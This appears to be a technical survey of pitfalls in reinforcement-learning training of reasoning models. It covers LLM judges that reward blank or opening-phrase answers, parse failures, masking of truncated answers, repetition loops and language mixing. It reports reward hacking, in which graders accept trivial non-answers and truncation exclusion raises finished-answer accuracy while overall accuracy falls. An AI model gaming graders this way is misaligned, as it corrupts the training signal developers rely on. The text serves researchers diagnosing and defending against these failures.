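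| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

These judges are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting lesson is that testing a judge on ordinary answers isn't enough to validate it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But ordinary answers contain an attempt at a solution, so the test didn't cover the kind of output that training eventually produced.

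The team trained the last judge in the table themselves. They kept only the first sentence of 20,000 answers, labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Training on the mixture nearly eliminated the false acceptances without reducing agreement with human graders. Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped in mathematics, lowering Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average false acceptance rate from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help, and on GSM8K it raised the rate to 95.5%.

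A team can run the same test before training by giving its judge blanks, punctuation and opening phrases as answers to a few hundred questions. During training, it makes sense to read the shortest rewarded answers. Many will be legitimate, since a complete answer can be as short as "12".

### When the grader finds no answer

Many graders look for the final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box or after the tag that closes the reasoning trace. If the grader finds nothing there, the result is a parse failure, which usually counts as a wrong answer even if the model solved the problem. Parse failures have at least four common causes.

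The simplest cause is the token limit. *PAEC* (2026), which tests a training method for reasoning models, reports that the limit cut off about a tenth of answers at the start of training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open reasoning models, reports an initial rate of about 40% with a limit of 8,000 tokens. This cause is easy to confirm because most generation software records whether an answer ended naturally or reached the limit. The next step is to let the model continue some of the truncated answers under a higher limit. If many of them finish correctly, the limit was too low.

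A higher token limit does not always help. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compares popular reinforcement learning techniques under the same conditions. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, more of the truncated answers were sensible but unfinished reasoning, while with 20,000, more of them were repetitive or never ended.

Another cause is the wrong prompt template, the fixed text around each question. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on five benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with its own model family's template and 0.0% with DeepSeek-R1's, which requires reasoning and answer tags. A researcher can check for this cause by running one checkpoint with several templates and with none. The check also helps in interpreting later results, because training can repair the damage, which looks like a large gain in reasoning. When Liu and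 colleagues trained a smaller model of the same family, it reached about 40% from each of the three starting points, given suitable questions.

The extractor, the part of the grader that finds and compares answers, may also be at fault. Zhao and colleagues report that math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, was right in 67% of cases on a benchmark for such graders, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. The DAPO team avoided the difficulty by rewriting its problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now gives the form of that answer as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19.

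Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, replaced a strict code checker with one that tries six or seven ways of comparing the output with the expected result. The new checker gave higher rewards, and training with it improved test accuracy faster. Higher rewards alone would be weak evidence that the checker was better, since a lenient checker may also accept wrong answers. The practical way to find out is to grade random samples of rejected and accepted answers by hand.

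Finally, the model may have learned the failure during training. In *Part I*, truncated answers from instruction-tuned models increasingly consisted of endless repetition as training progressed. Weaker models sometimes gave the correct answer and then continued aimlessly until they reached the length limit. The rule-based grader still extracted the answer and gave a reward of 1, so the reward log can record a truncated output as a success. To test for learned behavior, the researcher can run earlier checkpoints with the same prompts, limit, template and extractor. If the failure rate rises from one checkpoint to the next, training is the likely cause.

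### Whether to train on truncated answers

Developers disagree about how to treat answers that reach the length limit. These answers usually get a low reward, but some developers instead leave them out of the training loss, which is called masking or overlong filtering.

*DAPO* argues that without masking, a low reward can punish sound reasoning merely for being long, which adds noise to the training signal. When the team added masking to ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. It later added a length penalty, which is 0 for answers up to 16,384 tokens and then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens.

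The pseudonymous blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects that masking makes training differ from use. People who use the finished model still receive its overlong answers, but masking an overlong answer during training does not teach the model to avoid writing more like it. According to documentation that kalomaze quotes from verl, the software behind DAPO, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without masking. kalomaze does not object to the gradual penalty, which does discourage long answers.

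The Skywork team tested excluding truncated answers from both the loss and the group average. The accuracy of finished answers rose, but overall accuracy fell and the share of truncated answers increased. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* calls this "a form of reward hacking". Overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that finish, so it can fall even as finished answers improve. For example, if 80% finish and half of these are correct, overall accuracy is 40%, but if only 50% finish and 70% of these are correct, it is 35%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, the models trained with and without this exclusion were equally accurate.

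Penalizing truncated answers also teaches the model to be brief. In one of Skywork's models, the penalty reduced mean answer length from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a similar result from deliberately training with a low limit. A limit of 8,192 tokens improved token efficiency by 71% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average.

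Other results suggest that the best choice depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and code, found that masking helped at 8,000 tokens, but training without it worked better at 32,000. In *Part I*, the benefit was substantial at 8,000 and much smaller at 20,000. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which describes a mathematics model that uses coding tools, found no benefit. In that work, masking increased the share of overlong answers, possibly because many were repetitive and no longer received a penalty.

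It is plausible that masking helps when most truncated answers are good reasoning cut off by the length limit, and does harm when most are repetition. Skywork's result at 8,000 tokens doesn't fit this neatly, so the limit alone isn't enough to predict whether masking will help. Reading a few dozen truncated answers would show which kind a particular run is producing. Li and colleagues build a similar distinction into their training. They mask a random share of the truncated answers that the grader has not found wrong and whose last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. This was more stable than masking all of them or none.

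### Keeping truncated answers in the logs

Developers can keep masked answers in their logs even though the model doesn't learn from them. If they drop these answers, they lose the evidence they need to judge whether masking is working. In the Skywork experiment, a log of only finished answers would have shown steady improvement while the model got worse overall. In Mukherjee's run, such a log would have been empty after the collapse.

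*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse*, a training diary by the developer ironbar (2025), shows why the text of truncated answers is worth keeping. The model was learning to write programs that solve visual puzzles, and after about 5,000 steps its answers began to reach the 1,024-token limit. The developer first saw repeated text and tried a repetition penalty, but later found that the truncated answers contained gibberish instead, as if one wrong token had led the model away from the task. Early runs masked the truncated answers during training. Unmasking them didn't prevent the collapse, and a stronger KL penalty only delayed it.

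The diary's next steps include logging the prompt whenever an answer reaches the limit, so the developer can find the first cases, and recording the rewards of truncated answers. It would also help to save each truncated answer's text, its token count, the reason generation stopped and whether training masked the answer. If storage is short, saving a random sample of truncated answers from each stage of training is much better than saving none.

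## Repetition loops in reasoning models

Many answers that reach the token limit end in a loop, in which the model repeats the same text until the software stops it. GPT-2, a model from 2019, often did this, and researchers named the problem text degeneration. It became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centered models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes a training stage used for all six only to prevent loops.

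### Testing for a loop

The test in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. A short script can apply it:

1. Take tokens 1 to 30, then 2 to 31, and so on to the end of the output.
2. Count how often each sequence occurs.
3. Flag the output if the highest count is 20 or more.

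The sequences overlap, so the number of repeats needed depends on the length of the repeated text. A 100-token paragraph has to appear 20 times, a 12-token sentence 22 times in a row, and a single token 49 times in a row. A long row of zeros can therefore trigger the test.

The thresholds are deliberately strict. When Pipis and colleagues lowered them to 10 tokens and 10 appearances, the flagged share for one model rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the additional cases they inspected were false positives, such as an algebraic expression that recurred in a solution. Smaller changes, such as using 20 or 40 tokens instead of 30, changed the results by at most four percentage points.

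Other teams define loops differently. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) looks for a section that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) look for either a short sequence repeated at the very end of the output or four consecutive lines that are identical apart from their numbering. They ran both detectors on the same 400 outputs, and Liquid AI's flagged 181 while theirs flagged 74, so loop rates from different papers are hardly comparable.

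### Softer measures of repetition

The distinct n-gram share is the number of different n-token sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-token sequences. If a model writes a 12-token sentence 50 times, the 600 tokens contain 598 three-token sequences, but only 12 different ones, so the share is 2%. The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. These programs replace repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so repetitive text has a high ratio.

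Both measures can detect repetition that the 30-token test misses. Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and the other 41 were all "Volans". The line numbers kept changing, so no 30-token sequence recurred, but the list would still have an unusually low distinct share and a high compression ratio.

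Neither measure has a natural cutoff, because tables, code and long calculations are also repetitive. Both also depend on length, and a long sensible passage can mask a loop that starts late, so it is better to compute them on a fixed number of tokens, such as the last 1,000, than on whole outputs.

### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 7,200 answers per model, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per answer. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

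Every model looped at low temperatures, and less so as the temperature rose. These are the results at temperature 0:

| Model | Answers with a loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
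| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The most informative comparison is between the OpenThinker3 models and QwQ-32B, the larger model they were distilled from, meaning that they were trained to imitate its outputs. QwQ-32B looped in about 4% of its answers, and a model that imitated it perfectly would loop at the same rate. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its answers, so most of its looping probably comes from errors in what it learned.

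The models looped more often on hard problems. The team ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

The two Phi-4 models showed the opposite pattern, and reading their answers suggested why. They often solved the problem, gave the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that stage more often on easy problems. The loop test alone would not have distinguished these loops from those of a model stuck halfway through a proof.

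### When the next step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways in which imperfect learning can produce loops. The first, which they call risk aversion, can arise when the next step of a proof is hard to identify but restating something already established is easy. The model may take the easy step even if the hard one was more common in its training data.

Their Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. There are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct hard step. The training data takes that step with probability 1 − p and the easy step with probability p. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Its average training loss is

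−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)(log q₁ + … + log qₙ).

This is lowest when q₀ = p and each of the others equals (1 − p)/n, which means the learner matches how often each step occurs across all the situations combined.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each hard step gets a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, while the easy step keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step every time, even though the correct step appears 70% of the time in the training data. At this p, greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever the learner confuses three or more hard steps. If the easy step leads back to the same decision, the model loops indefinitely.

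The team reproduced the effect in a small model trained to navigate a graph. From the start, the model reached a junction with five branches, one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

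Real models are harder to analyze, but one trace fits the explanation. While solving a problem about sorting pairs of letters into words, the student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, got stuck restating that each word is a sorted pair. The team had both the student and its teacher continue the text from that point 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's contained a useful insight.

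### When the model repeats a mistake

Pipis and colleagues call the second mechanism temporally correlated errors. The model does move forward, but it makes the same wrong choice each time it returns to a decision.

One example is a problem about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must sum to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to sum to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not allowed. The model noticed the contradiction and started again, but made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle several more times.

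The graph experiment shows how small the underlying error can be. In this version, the branch taken in the training examples was random, so a perfect learner would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by only about 0.05, but its most likely branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to branches that had already failed, and accuracy was 44%. At the higher temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99%.

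The error in the digit problem was probably larger than this. Starting from the contradiction, the student corrected the mistake in 19 of 50 continuations at temperature 0.7, while the teacher corrected it in all 50, so the correct step may also have been hard for the student to learn.

### Why a higher temperature hides the problem

Raising the temperature gives the less likely steps a better chance. In the example with p = 0.3 and n = 5, the probabilities change as follows:

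| Temperature | Easy step | Correct step | Correct step for a perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

At temperature 1, the model soon leaves the loop, but it still takes the correct step only 14% of the time. It spends the rest of its attempts on wrong branches and restarts. The visible repetition disappears, but the output is still much longer than it should be.

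Pipis and colleagues measured this in a variant of the first graph task whose training examples sometimes explored wrong branches. At temperature 1, the trained model's answers averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. In the task with five equally good branches, where the errors were small, the trained model's answers were nearly the same length as a perfect learner's. A higher temperature is therefore a reasonable fix for small errors but not for large ones.

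In full-sized training, Liquid AI reduced looping by finding the token at which a loop begins and training the model to prefer other tokens at that position. The loop rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of one of its own models, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Before this training, benchmark scores improved as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterward, the models did best at low temperatures, so much of the apparent benefit of randomness had probably come from escaping loops.

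### Why a loop rarely ends by itself

Repetition makes further repetition more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured this by copying a sentence into a model's context several times. The probability that the model would repeat it again rose almost steadily with the number of copies before leveling off. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes the effect to repetition in the training data. A small amount may be enough. In one of the graph experiments by Pipis and colleagues, the probability of continuing a loop approached 1 when only 0.1% of the training examples were loops.

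The sampling software can then remove any remaining chance that the model leaves the loop. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that with a cutoff of 0.9, the loop's next token becomes the only candidate once its probability reaches 0.9.

Suppose a model is repeating a 12-token sentence and gives each token in it a probability of 0.99. With unrestricted sampling, it completes another copy with probability 0.99¹², or about 0.89, so on average it writes about eight more copies before it deviates. With top-p sampling at 0.9, it never deviates, because the repeated token is the only one kept at each step.

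Chen and Wang tested eleven open models on sentences and other short texts repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, for 71% to 100% of the texts, the model had no possible way out of the loop during the last ten repetitions. With unrestricted sampling, an exit was always possible, though it can be very unlikely. A researcher who finds loops at an ordinary temperature should therefore rerun the same prompts with top-p switched off before concluding anything about training.

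### Numerical loops and statement loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and others are puzzles with many dependent steps. A numerical loop repeats a group of digits for more than 500 tokens, and a statement loop repeats sentences.

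The two types respond differently to sampling settings. These are the rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Temperature | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.6 | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| 1.0 | 14.9% | 3.9% |

The settings also differed in how many candidate tokens they allowed, so temperature may not explain all of the change. Statement loops nearly vanished at the highest temperature setting, but about half of the numerical loops remained. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. At temperature 0.6, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning traces, had 19.0% numerical loops and 0.8% statement loops.

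Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. One sample problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, which would count as a loop for any model that writes each digit as a separate token.

Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' data, statement loops become less common as size increases within a model family. Combining them with numerical loops, or pooling model families, hides this pattern. At temperature 0.6, the statement loop rates for the 7B, 14B and 32B distilled Qwen models were 44.9%, 37.1% and 36.0%. For the 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models they were 10.4%, 5.4% and 4.3%, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%.

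Numerical loops tend to start in calculations whose digits naturally repeat, which fill the recent context with a pattern to copy. Statement loops tend to start when the model cannot solve the problem and keeps retrying, opening many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences in such traces into 200 groups by the model's internal activations. They found that the model began cycling through the same few groups while its wording still varied, before it started repeating itself verbatim.

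They used this early phase to predict statement loops. A simple classifier scores each sentence by its activations, and the system keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level. If the total stays above a threshold for several sentences, the system raises an alarm. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of loops before the repetition began, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead, and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs.

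That false alarm rate is too high for choosing which outputs to read. If 5% of 1,000 outputs loop, a detector that catches 76% of the loops with a 28% false alarm rate produces 38 correct alarms and 266 false ones. The detector also requires access to the model's activations, while the 30-token test requires only the text. A researcher reading finished outputs doesn't need advance warning of a loop.

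### Loops that reword themselves

In a semantic loop, a model repeats the same idea in different words, so the loop can continue to the token limit without triggering an n-gram test. Lazaridis and colleagues saw this when they allowed the larger Gemma 4 models 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to list facts such as the episodes of a television series. One model spent thousands of tokens on a single episode title, writing remarks such as "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over". The researchers suggest that the model could not recall the title, in which case suppressing repetition cannot help.

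A falling loop count can therefore be misleading. Lazaridis and colleagues applied Liquid AI's training method to Qwen3.5-4B and reran the 181 prompts whose outputs had been flagged. None of the new outputs triggered the detector, but 113 still reached the token limit. Some of these may have been slow progress rather than semantic loops, but the count doesn't show which.

Comparing passages by meaning catches some of these cases. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) splits each trace at its blank lines and compares every passage with the earlier ones using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It flags a passage if its similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.99. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of graduate-level science questions, this flagged 73% of passages at temperature 0 and 25% at 0.6. The threshold is so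 strict that it mostly finds near-copies, but a lower one would also flag legitimate checking.

It takes less work to list the outputs that reached the token limit, remove those that the 30-token test flags, and read a sample of the rest. Semantic loops should be common in that sample, along with sensible reasoning that reached the limit before finishing.

### Finding the cause of a loop

A loop usually points to imperfect learning, a problem too hard for the model, or a decoding setting, and several of these can contribute at once. The passage just before the first repeat is the most useful to read, since the thousands of tokens after the repeat add almost no information. Searching for "wait" is a poor way to find that passage. In one Liquid AI model, "Wait" began only 2.6% of loops, while "the", the most common starting token, began 11.4%.

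Comparing checkpoints also helps find the cause of loops. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports loops in 15.7% of outputs before SFT, 15.0% after SFT, 4.3% after preference training and 0.4% after RL with verifiable rewards. The last two stages included measures against looping. RL didn't cause the loops in this model. If the rate had risen during RL, the reward and the length limit would be the first things to check.

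Loops are rarely evidence that a model is pursuing an aim. Most earn no reward because they never reach an answer, and the mechanisms above can produce them without any incentive to repeat. The exception is when a grader accepts an answer and ignores the repetition after it, as in the *Part I* experiments.

A model that writes "I am looping" and then keeps looping is not necessarily aware of its situation. Xie and colleagues call models "self-aware" because a simple classifier can usually tell from their activations whether they are repeating themselves, but this shows only that the activations differ during a loop.

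Loops also make other faults harder to find, because they fill the top of any list of outputs sorted by length. After reading enough loops to identify the cause, a researcher should set the looping outputs aside and sort the rest again.

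## Language mixing in reasoning traces

Some reasoning traces change language partway through. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. Its reward did not depend on the content of the trace, so mixing languages did not lower it.

*DeepSeek-R1* links the language mixing to the base model's pretraining data, which was mostly Chinese and English. That explains why these two languages appeared, but not why the model switched between them.

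### A reward for staying in one language

For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a language consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. If correctness earns 1 point, a correct answer whose trace is 90% in the target language earns 1.9 in total, and a wrong answer whose trace is entirely in the target language earns 1.0, so correctness still matters more. But when all the answers to a question are correct, the language reward can favor some over others.

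The supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), tests this reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that also mixes languages during reinforcement learning. Over about 5,000 training steps, language consistency gradually fell without the reward and stayed stable with it. The plot of consistency covers only 0.86 to 1.00, so most of the text evidently stayed in the target language even without the reward. The model trained with the reward scored about the same on mathematics as the one trained without it, and slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek-AI accepted this loss because people find consistent traces easier to read.

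The reward did not end language mixing. *DeepSeek-R1* lists it as a remaining limitation, since the finished model may reason in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

### Measuring the mix

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied traces from a dozen or so models on prompts in up to 15 languages. They measured the amount of mixing in four steps:

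1. Split each trace into lines.
2. Have fastText guess the language of each line, and label the line "unknown" if its confidence is below 0.5.
3. Calculate the share of lines in each language, averaged over all traces in the dataset.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each language.

If the shares are 0.5 English, 0.2 French and 0.3 Chinese, the terms are about 0.35, 0.32 and 0.36, for an entropy of 1.03 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Text in a single language has an entropy of 0, and the maximum for three languages is about 1.10, when the split is even.

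Averaging across traces before taking the entropy can be misleading. If half of the traces are entirely in English and half entirely in French, the entropy is 0.69, although no trace mixes languages. Entropy also ignores the language of the prompt, so a trace written entirely in English for a Ukrainian prompt scores 0. To choose traces to read, it is better to calculate the entropy of each trace separately and list beside it the share of lines in the prompt's language.

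The detector also makes mistakes, since a short line or a line of symbols contains little evidence of its language. Wang and colleagues note that the "unknown" lines are usually either mostly symbols or a mixture of languages, so discarding them also discards some real mixing. For Arabic prompts, one model's traces appeared to contain Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Persian uses a form of the Arabic script, so some of the "Persian" lines may have been short lines of Arabic.

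*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule instead of a classifier to detect language switches. After formulas, digits and Greek letters are removed, the rule records every change between Chinese characters and Latin letters, except for single letters, function names such as "sin" and labels such as "ABCD". It can detect one English word in a Chinese sentence, which line-level detection would probably miss, but it cannot tell English from French, or Chinese from the Chinese characters used in Japanese.

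The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison between models. Li and colleagues tested several models on Chinese translations of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 27.1%, which seems to contradict DeepSeek-AI's account. Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding may explain the discrepancy. The choice of statistic may also explain it, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched less often but stayed in the other language longer. It wrote 0.82% of its tokens in the other language, compared with 0.38% for DeepSeek-R1, but averaged only about 2 switches in each answer that had any, compared with about 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

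### When models mix languages

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning traces for English and Chinese prompts mostly stayed in the prompt's language, while traces for Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts often included English, Chinese or both. Final answers mostly stayed in the prompt's language, so an answer in an unexpected language is a separate problem from language mixing in the trace.

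Mixing increased with difficulty. These are the entropies for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on multiple-choice questions, averaged over prompt languages:

| Subject | Elementary | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Physics | not tested | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Chemistry | not tested | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Computer science | not tested | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Science and mathematics subjects also had higher entropy than the humanities and social sciences, although the models' accuracy did not clearly show that the science questions were harder. Part of this gap may come from the detector, since technical traces contain more symbols. But the effect of difficulty is probably real, because it also appeared in logic puzzles about truth-telling knights and lying knaves, which depend much less on formulas. Entropy mostly rose as the number of knights and knaves increased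 from two to eight.

Distilled reasoning models mixed languages more than the models they started from. On the same puzzles, average entropy was 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 0.23 for the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For two Qwen models, it rose from 0.10 to 0.18 and from 0.17 to 0.26. If these figures are in nats and only two languages are involved, 0.07 corresponds to about 1% of lines in the second language and 0.23 to about 6%. The increase varied widely by prompt language. For the Llama model, entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.51 on Arabic prompts but only from 0.00 to 0.01 on English ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the distillation data was mostly English and Chinese, but DeepSeek-AI has not published the data's language composition.

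Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that shows what token each intermediate layer of a model would predict. On Hindi prompts, the distilled Llama model's layers mostly favored Latin-script tokens, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the final layers. This supports the idea that traces drift toward the languages in which a model is strongest.

A model may reason mainly in a language that is neither English nor the language of the prompt. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) collected traces from 17 models on prompts in 23 languages. For most prompt languages the traces were mainly in English, but for Arabic, Hindi and Thai they were often mainly in Chinese. The switches often had an ordinary function, such as translating part of the prompt or quoting it in its original language. A Chinese trace for a Thai prompt may therefore be normal for the model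 that wrote it.

Li and colleagues measured language switching at successive stages of training. On the Chinese problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched languages in 14.8% of its answers and its instruction-tuned version in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family that had gone through RL with verifiable rewards, switched in 77.4%. On English problems, none of the three exceeded 0.6%. The likely explanation is that SFT and RLHF favor answers in one language because people wrote or rated the examples, while a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the language used. The models also differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary.

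They also examined checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run on English problems. The share of answers that switched languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed answers scored higher than single-language ones through step 800, which would lead GRPO to reinforce mixing, but single-language answers scored higher at step 1,200. The evidence is thin, since all the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 answers per checkpoint. The initial 25% is also surprisingly high, because two larger distilled models never switched languages on English problems in the main test.

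### Whether mixing helps

To test whether mixing helps, Li and colleagues blocked all English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, which they take as strong evidence that mixing can improve reasoning. But on 118 questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction improved accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on these questions but still habitually switches to English.

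They acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself lower accuracy by forcing the model away from its usual output. A useful control would block an equal number of ordinary Chinese words and measure how much accuracy falls.

They also compared, at about 2,700 points in answers to the examination questions, a version of the answer that switched languages with one that did not. The switch made no difference to whether the final answer was correct in 76% of cases, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14%, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10%.

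Wang and colleagues restricted reasoning traces to particular scripts and found that the best script depended on the prompt's language. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts, reasoning only in Latin script or only in Chinese characters greatly improved accuracy, while reasoning in the prompt's own script gave the worst results. For Hindi prompts, switching to Latin script raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%, depending on the model. For English, French and Chinese prompts, the prompt's own script did about as well as no restriction, and other scripts did worse. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing either alone.

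That last result suggests a model benefits from using a language it is strong in, whether or not it mixes in another. Li and colleagues' results are compatible with this if QwQ-32B-Preview is stronger in English on MATH500, whose problems were originally in English, and in Chinese on the Chinese examination. Both teams cite DeepSeek-AI's experiment as a sign that mixing helps, but the slight loss on one coding benchmark is weak evidence for that.

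Lin and Jurgens compared mixed traces with one another, using a statistical model that adjusts for question difficulty and general model ability. Switches that used words with the right meaning were associated with correct answers, and irregular bursts of switching with wrong ones. The number of switches had no significant effect in their first set of about 7,000 traces, but dense switching was associated with wrong answers in a larger set of more than 80,000. These are correlations, and a model may switch more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

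An accuracy gain can also hide a change in the language of the responses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) edited the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B to suppress differences between languages. On school mathematics problems in eleven languages, the most accurate version raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of responses in the problem's language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

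They obtained similar gains without editing any activations, by giving the model worked examples in English and leaving the problem in its original language. For one model, GLM-Z1, they also added an instruction to answer in the problem's language. Accuracy rose from 70.8% with the original prompt to 74.6%, while 97.0% of responses were in the right language.

### When training abandons a language

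Reinforcement learning can make a model stop reasoning in the prompt's language almost entirely. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct with GRPO on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K. The Ukrainian share of words in the model's output fell from 98% to 0.3%, while accuracy on the Ukrainian problems rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. Most of the switch to English happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply.

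A reward that doesn't depend on language can still favor English. Before training, the model solved about 54% of the problems in Ukrainian and 80% of them in English. Suppose it writes eight traces for a Ukrainian problem, six in Ukrainian and two in English, and three of the Ukrainian traces and both English ones reach the correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each English trace an advantage of 0.77 and the Ukrainian traces an average advantage of −0.26, so training shifts the model toward English.

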